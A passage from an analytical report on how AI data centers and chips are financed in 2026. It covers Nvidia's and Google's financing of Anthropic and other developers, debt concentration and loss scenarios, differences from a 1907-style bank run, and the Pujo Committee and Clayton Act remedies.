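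Nvidia had already been backing purchases by OpenAI and others. Semafor's *Nvidia partners with lenders to finance AI infrastructure* (2026) interprets the plan as a sign that Nvidia will finance only so much of the boom alone. Roytburg (2026) notes that most of the money will come from third parties, which limits Nvidia's risk.

### Google's investment in Anthropic and its guarantees

Google first invested in Anthropic in April 2023, with $300 million. By July 2026 it had put in $13.3 billion and committed up to $30 billion more, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic had agreed to buy at least five gigawatts of computing capacity from Google Cloud.

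The additional money has conditions. Alphabet reported promising $20 billion, in notes or shares, to an unnamed private company if the company reaches operational and financial milestones through 2030. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Google also has a $10 billion option to buy Anthropic shares. The private company is almost certainly Anthropic. The two sums add up to $30 billion, though Alphabet does not confirm this breakdown.

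Google's guarantees have grown even faster than its investment. At the end of June, Alphabet's maximum exposure on its guarantees of data center payments was $43.8 billion, up from $16.9 billion six months earlier. Alphabet does not name the tenants, but the River Bend guarantee is an example. The exposure shrinks as the tenant pays rent. If the tenant defaults, Google can take over the lease and use the data center or sublet it. Parameter reports that Google has been negotiating to guarantee more than a dozen further leases for Anthropic, with a combined capacity of more than a gigawatt.

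### Could a cluster go ahead without them?

Three tests help show whether financiers have control: whether a borrower could raise the money without them, whether they act together, and whether they hold board seats or rights in the companies they fund.

The group to test is less obvious than it was in 1912, when the Pujo Committee was looking at J. P. Morgan & Co. and its allies. It could be the six firms in Nvidia's plan or the companies that guarantee other companies' debts and leases.

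Alphabet does not need either group. Its bond sales in the first half of 2026 raised more than the cost of a one-gigawatt cluster. Anthropic has enough cash to pay for about three such clusters, but Mowshowitz puts its compute commitments at about $800 billion, roughly six times its cash. Most of the money must therefore come from revenue, new shares or borrowing. Its borrowing has so far relied heavily on Google and Broadcom.

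A new developer with little revenue is in a much weaker position, and it depends more on guarantors than on lenders. If all six of Nvidia's partners refused to lend, the developer could still sell bonds to other investors, as long as a hyperscaler guaranteed its lease. If every possible guarantor refused, it would probably have to raise the whole $41 billion from shareholders, which few young companies could do.

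### Do the financiers act jointly?

The leading bankers of 1912 regularly shared security issues among themselves and avoided bidding for one another's clients. There is no public evidence of a similar understanding among Nvidia's six partners. Nvidia describes the platforms as independent, and Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* (2026) reports that each firm will evaluate opportunities.

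They do have many ties to one another and to the chip makers:

- Apollo and Blackstone arranged Anthropic's chip leases together, and Converge Digest's *Broadcom, Apollo, and Blackstone Launch AI XPV Platform* describes a financing platform they run with Broadcom, one of Nvidia's competitors.
- Nvidia works with BlackRock in the AI Infrastructure Partnership and was a founding investor in KKR's data center company, Helix.
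- Goldman Sachs leads Anthropic's share sale, alongside Morgan Stanley and twenty other banks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that it also had the lead position on the SpaceX and OpenAI listings.

Lenders often share large deals, so none of this is suspicious in itself. But six firms that work together this often may not give a borrower six independent chances at financing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he approached only six firms and none turned him down. This is weak evidence of coordination, since each firm may simply have liked the deal.

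Lenders could also all refuse the same developer without any agreement, if each requires a guarantee from a highly rated company and the developer has none. Axios observes that the Nvidia plan and similar deals are based on the assumption that no AI lab will find a much more efficient method. Financiers with hundreds of billions of dollars secured on chips might hesitate to fund a developer whose method needed far fewer of them, because its success would reduce the value of their collateral. This is speculative, but it resembles the worry in 1912 that a banker would not finance a competitor to railroads he had already invested in.

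### Seats and contract rights

Anthropic's financiers have less formal power over it than Morgan's partners had over the companies on whose boards they sat. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of shares with almost no voting rights. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects the majority of the board. On most other matters, a company owned by the founders will have 50.1 percent of the votes.

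The financiers' power comes from contracts instead. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the agreements that Anthropic filed with its S-1. Google can condition up to $30 billion of funding on revenue targets. Amazon's funding depends partly on how much computing capacity arrives, and the agreements limit its stake to 12 percent. Broadcom charges a higher interest rate on new notes during a contractual "Breach Period".

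None of these terms lets a financier choose Anthropic's chief executive or tell it which models to train. The terms matter most when the company is short of money. Missing a revenue target matters little to a developer with $131 billion in the bank, but it could matter a lot to the same developer after two bad years.

Anthropic is also only one borrower, and its structure is unusual. Parekh expects OpenAI to list in 2027, and until it lists, no comparable set of OpenAI contracts is available to examine.

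### A hypothetical cluster with six lenders and one guarantor

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of each participant's percentage share. A market with one participant therefore has the maximum score of 10,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

Suppose six lenders each provide one-sixth of the money for a cluster and one hyperscaler guarantees the tenant's lease.

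| Measured by | Calculation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | 6 × 16.67² | about 1,667 |
| Guarantor | 1 × 100² | 10,000 |

Counting only the lenders would miss the guarantor, which might be able to block the project. If one of the six lenders left, the other five could each raise their share from 16.7 to 20 percent. If the guarantor left, all six might leave too, because they had lent on the strength of its credit.

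The index is meant for markets, which seriously limits its use for a single project. Any project with one guarantor scores 10,000, even if ten other companies would willingly replace that guarantor. If three companies supplied equal shares of all such guarantees, the market would score 3,333. It is more useful to count the companies that have both a strong enough credit rating and a reason to back an AI developer's rent. Google, Meta, Nvidia and Broadcom have all given some form of support, so there is more than one such company, but there are probably few.

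### When the financier is also supplier, landlord and competitor

Several of the companies that finance Anthropic also sell it chips or computing capacity, and some compete with it. J. P. Morgan & Co., by contrast, did not run a railroad in competition with its railroad clients.

| Company | Supports Anthropic with | Sells or rents to Anthropic | Develops competing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Investment and lease guarantees | Chips and cloud capacity | Yes |
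| Amazon | Investment | Chips and cloud capacity | Yes |
| Broadcom | Notes in place of rent, and support for residual values | Leased chips | No |
| SpaceX | No known funding | Computing capacity | Yes |
| Apollo and Blackstone | Debt for leased chips | Nothing | No |

This gives Google ways to hold Anthropic back that no banker had, since a banker who refused a railroad's bonds could not also cut off its steel. Google could keep lending but deliver chips late, give its own models priority or raise its prices. It could probably also infer something about Anthropic's plans from how much capacity Anthropic orders.

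Google also sells Anthropic's models to its own customers through its cloud marketplace, as does Amazon. EconoTimes reports that cloud marketplaces like these accounted for 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023.

Google's right to take over leases creates another conflict of interest. S&P Global reports that Google is short of computing capacity and is renting some from other companies at higher cost. If Anthropic got into trouble while demand for AI was strong, Google could take over its data centers when it badly needed them. The Corn Exchange Bank had a similar conflict over the Mechanics and Traders Bank in 1907. The right would be worth much less if Anthropic defaulted because demand for AI had collapsed, since Google would then owe rent on data centers that were in little demand.

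SpaceX rents data center capacity to Anthropic and competes with it through xAI, the AI developer SpaceX owns. It is not known to have invested in Anthropic. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two groups of data centers, under an agreement that runs to May 2029. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Alphabet owned about $94 billion of SpaceX shares at the end of June, so Google has a financial interest in this supplier as well.

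### Circular financing as a source of control

In circular financing, a supplier invests in or guarantees a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products. People usually object that this can inflate sales, but it can also give the supplier control over what the customer buys.

Anthropic's agreement with Broadcom is an unusually clear case of a supplier financing its customer. An Anthropic subsidiary leases chips from Broadcom and owes rent every quarter. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash. Anthropic receives no cash from the notes, so it cannot use this credit to buy chips from Nvidia.

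The notes are expensive credit, but they let Anthropic use the chips years before it has to pay for them. Interest is normally 9 percent a year, and Broadcom adds it to the debt each quarter instead of collecting it. If Anthropic put off $1 billion of rent for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion, or about $1.90 billion at the 13 percent rate for notes issued during a Breach Period.

Nvidia's plan also favors Nvidia as a supplier, since the platforms finance its products. A developer that wanted chips from a small new manufacturer would have to find its own lenders. Circular financing may therefore influence whose chips a developer uses more than whether it can build at all.

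Nvidia replies that the plan addresses the concern about circular financing because independent investors will supply the money and judge each project. This is a good reply to the claim that Nvidia is creating its own demand, since investors who bear most of any loss have a strong reason to refuse bad customers. It is a weaker reply to the concern about control, because Nvidia decides which projects get its support for residual values, and those projects will be easier to finance.

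Circular financing is also too small to explain all of Anthropic's cloud commitments. EconoTimes reports that Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic, while Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services through April 2036. Even if Anthropic spent all of Amazon's investment on those services, it would cover only about a sixth of the total. Anthropic has to find the rest elsewhere, mostly from customers if its business succeeds.

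### The case that funding is contestable

There is a strong case that no financier or group of financiers could block a frontier cluster today.

Developers have many alternatives and use them. Forkast lists Amazon, Google, SpaceX, AMD and Microsoft among Anthropic's suppliers, and reports a $10 billion deal for a site in Norway and early talks with Meta. Capefearadvisors also reports a 20-year lease in Kentucky. If Google had refused to deal with Anthropic in 2026, Anthropic would have lost an important supplier but still had several others.

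Much of Anthropic's capital came from investors who do not sell it computing capacity. Google and Amazon, which do, invested $13.3 billion and $18 billion, a little over a fifth of the $141 billion Anthropic has raised. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026. A stock market listing would let it raise money from many more investors. If the Pujo Committee was right about the power of the leading underwriters, a railroad in 1912 had no comparable way to raise money without them.

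The lenders have alternatives too, which makes it harder for any chip maker to control them. Apollo and Blackstone work with both Nvidia and Broadcom. River Bend's switch from a bank loan to bonds suggests that no particular lender was essential.

The strongest evidence may be that Google has spent billions of dollars helping a competitor. Google has good reasons to continue. At the end of June, Alphabet valued its shares in private companies at $124.3 billion, and most of that was in one company, almost certainly Anthropic. If Google ruined Anthropic, it would lose much of that value, along with one of its largest cloud customers. Nvidia has a similar reason to help new developers get started, because it gains from having more buyers.

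This case is convincing for Anthropic and OpenAI under the conditions of 2026, but less convincing for a newcomer. Google began supporting Anthropic in 2023, which does not show that it would now help a fourth or fifth competitor reach the same size. If Google, Amazon and Nvidia have already backed the developers they prefer, a new developer may find that every potential guarantor has a stake in a competitor.

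Almost all the evidence also comes from a boom, when lenders are competing for deals. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay for its computing capacity while its customers can leave at any time. If demand slowed, Anthropic might miss the revenue targets it must meet to receive Google's money when it needed that money most. Google would then have real power over Anthropic, even though it could not have blocked the company in 2026.

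The public evidence suggests that a few guarantors could keep out a newcomer, and that suppliers could gain a great deal of influence over an established developer in a downturn. It does not show that anyone has the kind of control over compute that the Pujo Committee said Morgan had over credit.

### What data are missing

The most useful missing evidence is a record of which financiers refused to fund a project and whether another lender stepped in. Companies announce the deals they sign but rarely disclose this. The Pujo Committee could at least call bankers as witnesses and ask them about refusals. Without such a record, it is hard to distinguish a market where nobody can block a project from one where people don't propose projects they expect financiers to reject.

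In the published contracts, Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out the prices of its chips, the revenue targets for Google's funding, the amounts of capacity that unlock Amazon's funding, and several of the prices at which notes convert into shares. Without the targets, outsiders cannot judge how close Anthropic is to losing access to the money.

Alphabet reports $43.8 billion in lease guarantees but does not list the tenants, so outsiders cannot tell how much is for Anthropic. Capefearadvisors notes that Google and Amazon, the suppliers in the large cloud deals, also report those deals only as part of larger totals.

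Nvidia has not said whether its support for residual values would cover the first losses on a project or only losses beyond a certain point. If Nvidia takes the first losses, the financiers have less reason to be careful, and their independence matters less. Most of the investors in the special purpose vehicles are also unknown, so the same few insurers and sovereign funds could be funding deals that look separate.

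## How compute finance could fail, and how that differs from a bank run

J. P. Morgan & Co. could stop a railroad from raising money while risking little of its own, because it sold the bonds on to banks and insurers. In compute finance too, the companies that control funding can be different from those exposed to losses. Control is concentrated if a few companies can stop a project from raising money, and exposure is concentrated if a few companies would bear the losses or many investors would lose money for the same reason. A life insurer with bonds from ten data centers can't stop an eleventh from raising money, but it could lose money on all ten if they have the same tenant. Google has both control and exposure at River Bend because it guaranteed the rent.

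Adding lenders may do nothing to reduce the risk that they all lose money at once. If sixty lenders replaced Nvidia's six partners, a developer would have many more places to ask for money. But if all sixty relied on rent from Meta, they would still all be exposed to losses if Meta stopped paying.

Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, gives the example of two Meta data centers. The financing vehicle for Hyperion in Louisiana borrowed roughly $27 billion, and another borrowed about $12.5 billion for a campus in El Paso, Texas. Funds run by Blue Owl own most of the first project, and funds run by BlackRock own most of the second. When the rating agency S&P changed its outlook on Meta to negative, it did the same for both vehicles. An investor who had bought both bonds to spread the risk was therefore exposed to Meta through each of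 them.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, has examined the same structures in a bulletin, *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026). The bulletin notes that a rising share of AI investment is paid for with long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements, which companies do not record as debt. It also traces how the off-balance-sheet vehicles turn hyperscalers' leases into rated bonds, according to Universal Asset Owners' *BIS paper says off-balance-sheet AI debt concentrates risk on a few hyperscalers*. The BIS put lending to AI firms at 8 percent of all private credit, which is enough to hurt some funds badly, though most private credit goes elsewhere.

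### What the Federal Reserve counted

On November 13, 2026, the Federal Reserve published a Financial Stability Report with a new section on borrowing for data centers. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026) give the main figures. Some of these figures cover only seven companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle.

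| Measure | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Debt issued for advanced computing by October | Over $680 billion | New borrowing |
| Public debt outstanding for advanced computing | Over $1.1 trillion | Total owed, leaving out private loans |
| Leases the seven companies have signed but not begun | Over $1 trillion | Future rent |
| Purchase commitments and guarantees at the seven companies | Over $2 trillion | Future purchases, plus payments that may never fall due |
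| Exposure of the largest US banks | Close to $1 trillion | Claims on large technology companies, data center developers, special purpose vehicles, private credit vehicles and utilities |

Borrowers issued only $130 billion of such debt in all of 2023. Since then, advanced computing's share of the bonds issued by highly rated companies outside finance has risen from less than 6 percent to about 31 percent.

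The rows add up to almost $6 trillion, a total that measures neither what anyone owes nor what anyone could lose. The first two rows overlap because bonds a company sold in September count as both new borrowing and outstanding debt. Two other figures from November are also easy to confuse. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026) reports that AI-linked borrowing should exceed $800 billion in 2026. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, used the same number in a November 16 speech for the debt on the seven companies' balance sheets, which includes bonds from earlier years.

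The lease and contract figures are also undiscounted, so a dollar due in 2040 counts as much as a dollar due tomorrow. A lease at $1 billion a year for 15 years adds $15 billion to the Federal Reserve's total, but a company could meet all the payments by setting aside about $9.7 billion today, earning 6 percent interest.

A single building can also appear in several rows. River Bend's $3.25 billion of notes count as debt, Google's guarantee of the rent that repays them counts as a guarantee, and any bank loan to a fund that owns some of the notes counts as bank exposure. If the tenant stopped paying, a single loss would pass from one of these parties to another.

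The $2 trillion row combines the companies' own leases and contracts with their guarantees for other companies, which are a very different kind of promise. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, recalculated the off-balance-sheet total from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion. Leases yet to start came to $1.14 trillion, and purchase and supply contracts to $1.93 trillion. Guarantees for other companies, counted at their maximum value, came to $115 billion, about 4 percent of the total. Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus, signed in August, raises the guarantees to $220 billion, or about 7 percent.

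Most of the $3 trillion is money that very large companies have agreed to spend on their own operations. Alphabet's $707 billion of contracts includes content, which probably has little to do with data centers. In a slump, a hyperscaler would have to honor its purchase contracts whether or not other companies were in trouble, but it would pay on a guarantee only after another company had failed.

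The bank figure counts both a loan to Microsoft and a loan to a half-built data center with no tenant as exposure, although the second is far riskier. The Federal Reserve described the banking system as sound and resilient, and it evaluates these exposures in its annual stress test of large banks. The figures do show how many institutions have a stake in the same few tenants.

### From a missed rent payment to an insurer's loss

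Suppose an AI company rents a finished data center from a special purpose vehicle under a lease that no one has guaranteed, and then stops paying.

1. **The vehicle runs short.** Rent is its only income, and it may have little to spare. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for Hyperion, which Schmedders cites, is $1.12 of available cash for every $1 due on the debt. A fall of more than about 11 percent in that cash would leave the vehicle unable to pay in full.
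2. **The owner looks for another tenant.** This is easy if only one AI company has failed and others are short of capacity. If the tenant failed because demand for AI fell, other data centers will be empty too and the rent will be lower.
3. **The owner loses its investment.** If the new rent can't support the debt, the lenders can take over the property. Owners may have put in very little. At River Bend, Hut 8's share was about a twentieth of the cost.
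4. **The lenders bear the rest.** The Federal Reserve found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private debt vehicles hold the riskier slices of this debt. An insurer would write down its bonds and absorb the loss with its own capital. Its customers' policies would be at risk only if the losses used up that capital.
5. **Banks come last.** A bank that has lent to a private credit fund normally gets its money back before the fund's investors do, so it loses only if the fund does very badly.

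Throughout this sequence, the people who lose money may also stop lending. An insurer that loses a lot on one data center is likely to ask for better terms on the next one, or refuse to finance it.

A guarantee shifts losses from lenders to the guarantor. Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio covers certain cases in which the tenant becomes insolvent or fails to pay, according to Cape Fear Advisors. It takes effect as each lease begins, so it offers no protection if the project collapses during construction. The guarantee then shrinks over 20 years.

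How much a partial guarantee helps depends on the level of losses at which it begins. Suppose a project cost 100, with 10 from the owner and 90 from lenders, and the lenders can sell it for only 60 after a default.

| Who bears the loss of 40 | No guarantee | Guarantor covers the lenders' first 25 of losses | Guarantor covers up to 25, after lenders lose 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 10 | 10 | 10 |
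| Lenders | 30 | 5 | 20 |
| Guarantor | 0 | 25 | 10 |

Both guarantees have a maximum of 25, but the lenders lose four times as much under the second, so it matters that Nvidia has not said which kind its financing platforms will offer.

A further difficulty with guarantees from suppliers is that Nvidia would most likely have to pay when AI companies were failing and buying fewer chips. A guarantor whose business had nothing to do with AI would be more reliable but would have much less reason to give the guarantee.

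AI firms also rely on one another for investment. Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Circular relationships among AI firms*, found that other AI firms supplied 55.2 percent of the money invested in AI firms between 2021 and 2025. By value, 46.4 percent of these investments were between firms that also had a supply relationship. A tenant that needed new capital in a slump would therefore be asking many of its usual investors for money just as their own sales fell.

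Investors can lose money even if every tenant pays. Schmedders points out that a hyperscaler might announce that it will spend less. Bonds from several projects would then fall in price, and lenders might refuse to make new loans or refinance old ones. A neocloud that had counted on borrowing again could fail even though no one had broken a contract.

### Chips that lose value faster than the loan shrinks

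Chips are riskier collateral than buildings because they age quickly, while a building can often be put to another use or let to a later tenant. Suppose a neocloud buys chips for 100, borrows 80 and repays 16 a year, plus interest. If the chips lose 25 in value each year, then after three years they are worth 25 and the neocloud still owes 32.

| End of year | Value of chips | Loan still owed | Difference |
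|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | +20 |
| 1 | 75 | 64 | +11 |
| 2 | 50 | 48 | +2 |
| 3 | 25 | 32 | −7 |
| 4 | 0 | 16 | −16 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lender starts with a margin of 20. The margin shrinks by 9 a year and runs out after about two years and three months, even though the neocloud makes every payment on time. At the end of the third year, the neocloud owes 32 against chips worth 25. If it failed then and had no other assets, the lender would recover at most 78 percent of what it was owed.

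This becomes a problem only if customers stop paying enough to cover the loan, which could happen if their contracts end before it is repaid. *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes a $2.6 billion loan to CoreWeave, a large neocloud, that lasts about five years and relies on customer contracts averaging about three. The neocloud in the example would owe 32 against chips worth 25 when its contracts ended. If 25 is roughly what the chips can still earn, new customers will not pay enough to clear the debt.

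CoreWeave's actual terms are milder than those in the example. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that this loan financed 70 percent of the cost of the chips and that CoreWeave guarantees it. Loans of this kind run for 4.5 to 4.75 years. If the neocloud in the example borrowed 70 and repaid it evenly over 4.5 years, it would owe about 23 after three years, slightly less than the chips were worth. The worst year-end shortfall would be about 8 instead of 16.

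Chips may also last longer than four years. CoreWeave's lenders assumed that the chips lose value evenly over six years, according to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). On that assumption, the chips would be worth 50 after three years, and the balance on the loan of 70 would never exceed their value. Nvidia's evidence about its older chips somewhat supports the longer life.

A sudden fall in price is more dangerous than a steady one, especially early, when the loan is largest. If a much better chip halved the value of the old ones at the end of the first year, only 37.5 of collateral would back the original loan of 64. Lenders can plan much more easily for chips that lose a quarter of their original price every year than for a new product or several bankrupt neoclouds renting out their chips at once.

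A neocloud that owes 32 and whose only assets are chips worth 25 is insolvent. An emergency loan would let it pay this month's bills, but its debts would still exceed its assets by 7. Knickerbocker Trust, by contrast, may well have been solvent.

### What a bank has that a data center does not

The most important difference is that banks owe depositors money on demand. A depositor in 1907 who heard a rumor had a good reason to withdraw money before others did, even if the rumor was false. If holders of River Bend's notes lose confidence, they can't demand their money back. They can sell the notes to another investor at a lower price, but the sale takes no cash from the vehicle, which can go on collecting rent and paying interest while the price of its notes falls.

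Banks also create money. When a bank makes a loan, it credits the borrower's account with a new deposit, which the borrower can spend. If banks fail or stop lending, the amount of money in the economy can shrink, and people with no connection to the failed banks find it harder to pay their debts. A private credit fund instead lends money that its investors already had. If a data center defaults, the investors are poorer, but other people's bank deposits remain. However, banks lend to private credit funds, and a bank with large enough losses would cut back its other lending.

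A bank run can also disrupt payments. Once the National Bank of Commerce stopped settling Knickerbocker's checks, customers could not use their deposits normally, however healthy their own businesses were. A bankrupt data center can keep operating, because the chips are already in place and a new owner would rather earn a little from them than leave them switched off. Customers might face higher prices or have to move to another provider, but a missed bond payment does not by itself shut down the servers. A widespread technical failure at a cloud company could disrupt payments, and the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns about heavy reliance on a few outside technology providers. That is a risk of outages, which can happen even at a company with excellent finances.

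Cash is also fungible: any dollar can replace any other. In 1907 Morgan could take money from one bank and use it to pay depositors at another within hours. Chips are much harder to redeploy. Cape Fear Advisors notes that data centers rarely move an installed rack of chips, and that the loan agreements of CoreWeave and two other neoclouds bar them from selling their servers in the ordinary course of business. An hour of computing is easier to exchange than the chip that produces it, but a customer may still need a particular type of chip, or thousands of them in one place. And a neocloud with a payment due on Friday needs cash, so spare computing capacity elsewhere would not help it.

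The last difference is that stopping a panic for a few months can save an illiquid bank but is likely to leave the owner of unused chips worse off. A bank with sound 60-day loans usually becomes safer if it can survive for 60 days, because its borrowers repay it, and the delay costs very little. Chips that sit idle for a year lose a year of income and, in the example above, a quarter of their original value. Storing chips for a crisis, as a bank stores cash, would not work either, because they would be out of date by the time they were needed.

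These differences make a sudden collapse less likely and a slow one harder to repair. Nobody would have to decide within hours whether to save River Bend. But if AI companies have built too much, calming investors will not make the extra chips worth what they cost.

### What could still resemble a run

The vehicles owe money on fixed dates, but some of the funds that own their debt let investors withdraw sooner. A mutual fund generally allows withdrawals on any business day, even if its bonds don't mature for decades. If many investors withdraw, the fund has to sell bonds, which lowers prices and gives the remaining investors a reason to withdraw too. Call loans had much the same weakness in 1907.

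Private credit showed signs of strain before any major AI tenant had defaulted. Business development companies are funds that lend mainly to smaller private companies, and some of them hold AI debt. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026), summarizing the Federal Reserve's report, says that their prices had fallen, investors were withdrawing more than they put in, and funds were still limiting withdrawals. These withdrawals may have had little to do with AI, since most private credit goes to other industries.

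Limits on withdrawals keep a fund from having to sell everything at once. New York's banks restricted withdrawals in 1907 for the same reason. A fund's investors should know about the limits in advance, which makes them less of a shock. But the limits may also encourage investors to ask for their money before withdrawals are restricted.

The case of the bond manager Pimco shows the advantage of selling first. Schmedders reports that its funds put about $18 billion into debt for a Meta data center and $10 billion into debt for an Oracle one. By late October 2026 Pimco had sold about half of each holding at a profit, and new borrowing then pushed bond prices down. Pimco faced no run, and one sale proves little about how others would behave, but investors who watched this happen would have learned that they can lose money by waiting to sell.

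Hedge funds' use of borrowed money was at its highest since the data began in 2013, according to Yicai, and a small number of funds accounted for much of it. A hedge fund that has borrowed to buy AI shares may have to sell quickly when prices fall, because its lenders will ask for more collateral. EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026) reports that Barr was more worried about this than about direct losses on AI debt.

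Refinancing is the other way to get something like a run. A company with a five-year asset and a one-year loan needs someone to lend to it again next year. Each lender's decision depends partly on what it expects other lenders to do, because a loan to a company that no one else will refinance is likely to end in default. A healthy borrower could fail because lenders expected it to. Cape Fear Advisors lists one such case, a one-year bridge loan on which the data center company Core Scientific has drawn $925 million. A bridge loan funds a borrower until it arranges longer-term financing. River Bend should avoid the problem, because it will have nothing left to refinance.

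The official totals do not show how much AI debt falls due in each of the next few years. The same total could be reassuring or alarming depending on those dates, because lenders would have no chance next spring to refuse to refinance a trillion dollars that is due in 2042.

Poor information would make any of these problems worse. Barr said that selloffs can intensify when "it is hard to know where risk resides." A bond investor today may know as little as a depositor did in 1907, with no information about who the tenant is or how much of its rent a guarantor covers. The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026) quotes the BIS's more specific concern that borrowers may pledge the same asset more than once. If that has happened, some lenders have less collateral than they believe, and they will find out only when they try to claim it.

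The BIS also warned in June that the damage to credit markets could be comparable to 2008. The warning was about a general reassessment of risk, which the BIS thought either higher interest rates or an AI bust could set off, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. Data center debt differs in structure from the mortgage finance of 2008, because much of it is long-term, while banks and other lenders then relied heavily on short-term borrowing. The comparison with 2008 is therefore more convincing for hedge funds and for investors who can withdraw their money than for the vehicles that own the data centers.

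Compute finance has already been partly tested. Schmedders estimates that companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion in stock market value between June and mid-November 2026. Lenders became more selective but kept lending, and Hut 8 signed its latest lease on December 1. Cape Fear Advisors found that interest rates on this year's equipment loans ranged from 7 percent for one that relied on a Meta contract to as much as 16.9 percent for Fermi, a developer with weaker backing. In a true panic, lenders would probably refuse both loans. But the hyperscalers kept spending heavily throughout those months, so the test did not include a cut in their spending, the event Schmedders fears most.

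### Could the hyperscalers absorb the losses?

The best reason to expect a manageable outcome is that the companies behind much of this debt earn a lot of money. The Federal Reserve compared the AI boom with the telecommunications boom that began in the 1990s and found that, at least until 2026, hyperscalers had needed to borrow less because they could fund so much of their spending from their own cash flow. Barr noted that the hyperscalers' cumulative spending and borrowing had not yet passed the telecommunications companies' totals. He thought direct losses were a smaller concern because the debt was still limited and the largest banks had strong capital.

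The guarantees look affordable in total. If every tenant failed and every guarantor had to pay its maximum, they would owe $220 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That is a little more than Alphabet plans to spend on capital projects in 2026, and the payments would be spread over many years. A guarantor that took over a lease would also get the use of a data center.

Nvidia's share of the $220 billion is less comforting. It is nearly half the total, and almost all of it is for one campus and one tenant. CoreWeave also depends on Nvidia, which has agreed to buy its unsold computing capacity until 2032. Cash at Microsoft or Amazon does not help a lender whose guarantee comes from Nvidia, and some borrowers have no guarantor.

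The hyperscalers' cash must also cover about $3 trillion in leases and purchase contracts, roughly 14 times the guarantees, which they owe even if demand disappoints. Schmedders cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that AI revenue through 2030 will fall $4.9 trillion short of what data center owners need to cover their costs and earn a decent return. Part of that gap is profit the owners would fail to make, but even a much smaller shortfall could use up a hyperscaler's spare cash and force it to borrow.

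Hyperscalers may be able to absorb losses without having agreed to do so. Meta can leave Hyperion early and pay no more than its capped guarantee. Other hyperscalers can let contracts expire, order fewer chips and cancel projects they have not yet committed to. These decisions would protect the hyperscalers' own bondholders, but the losses would fall on neoclouds, data center owners and their lenders, who had borrowed or lent expecting the hyperscalers to keep renting.

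## Separating financiers from the companies they fund

The Pujo Committee's main remedy for the control of credit was to cut bankers' ties to one another and to the companies they financed. In its report to the U.S. House of Representatives, it called a ban on interlocking directorates among potentially competing financial institutions the "first and foremost step". The ban would let a national bank director sit on the board of one local trust company, because trust companies did somewhat different business, but not on the board of any other local bank. Congress could not regulate state-chartered banks directly, so the committee proposed barring their directors from the boards of national banks in the same city.

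The committee reasoned that banks with the same directors would only pretend to compete. A shared director would also know a borrower's affairs at several banks and could use that knowledge against the borrower. Some bankers objected that there were too few able men to fill separate boards. The committee pointed to George Reynolds, whose Chicago bank had the second-largest deposits in the country and who refused to be a director of any company that dealt with it.

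The committee also wanted to stop large companies from naming one banker as their sole fiscal agent, with the exclusive right to sell their securities. Banning these contracts would not have been enough, because the leading bankers also had a rule of "banking ethics" against bidding for one another's clients. The committee therefore proposed that railroads sell their securities through competitive bids, or under rules set by the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. The commission would have had the power to investigate bankers who agreed not to bid against one another. The committee left out industrial companies because it doubted that Congress had the power to include them.

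Louis Brandeis, a Boston lawyer who later joined the Supreme Court, thought these measures were too narrow to break the money trust. In *Other People's Money*, he pointed out that the National Bank of Commerce had 38 directors and New York had 37 trust companies, so under the committee's exception the bank could have had a director at every one. The committee also wanted to limit boards to 13 members, which would have reduced the problem. Brandeis wanted the ban on shared directors to cover all large competing corporations. He also wanted to stop a corporation from doing business with any firm in which one of its directors had an interest, even as a small shareholder.

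### What the Clayton Act enacted

The Clayton Act of 1914 drew on both plans. Section 8 restricted shared directors, and section 10 restricted railroads' business with their own directors' firms.

| Practice | Pujo Committee | Brandeis | Clayton Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared directors at competing banks | Ban, with an exception for one trust company | Ban without the exception | Section 8 banned many of them at larger banks |
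| Shared directors at competing industrial companies | Ban in principle, but not in its draft bill | Ban at large companies | Section 8 banned them if one company had more than $1 million of capital |
| Business between a company and its directors' firms | Limits at national banks only | Ban at all large companies | Section 10 restricted it for railroads and other common carriers |
| Sole fiscal agents | Ban | Break the bankers' hold by removing them from boards | Nothing specific |
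| Competitive bids for railroad securities | Required, unless the regulator set other rules | Not his main remedy | Required only if the railroad shared a director with the buyer |

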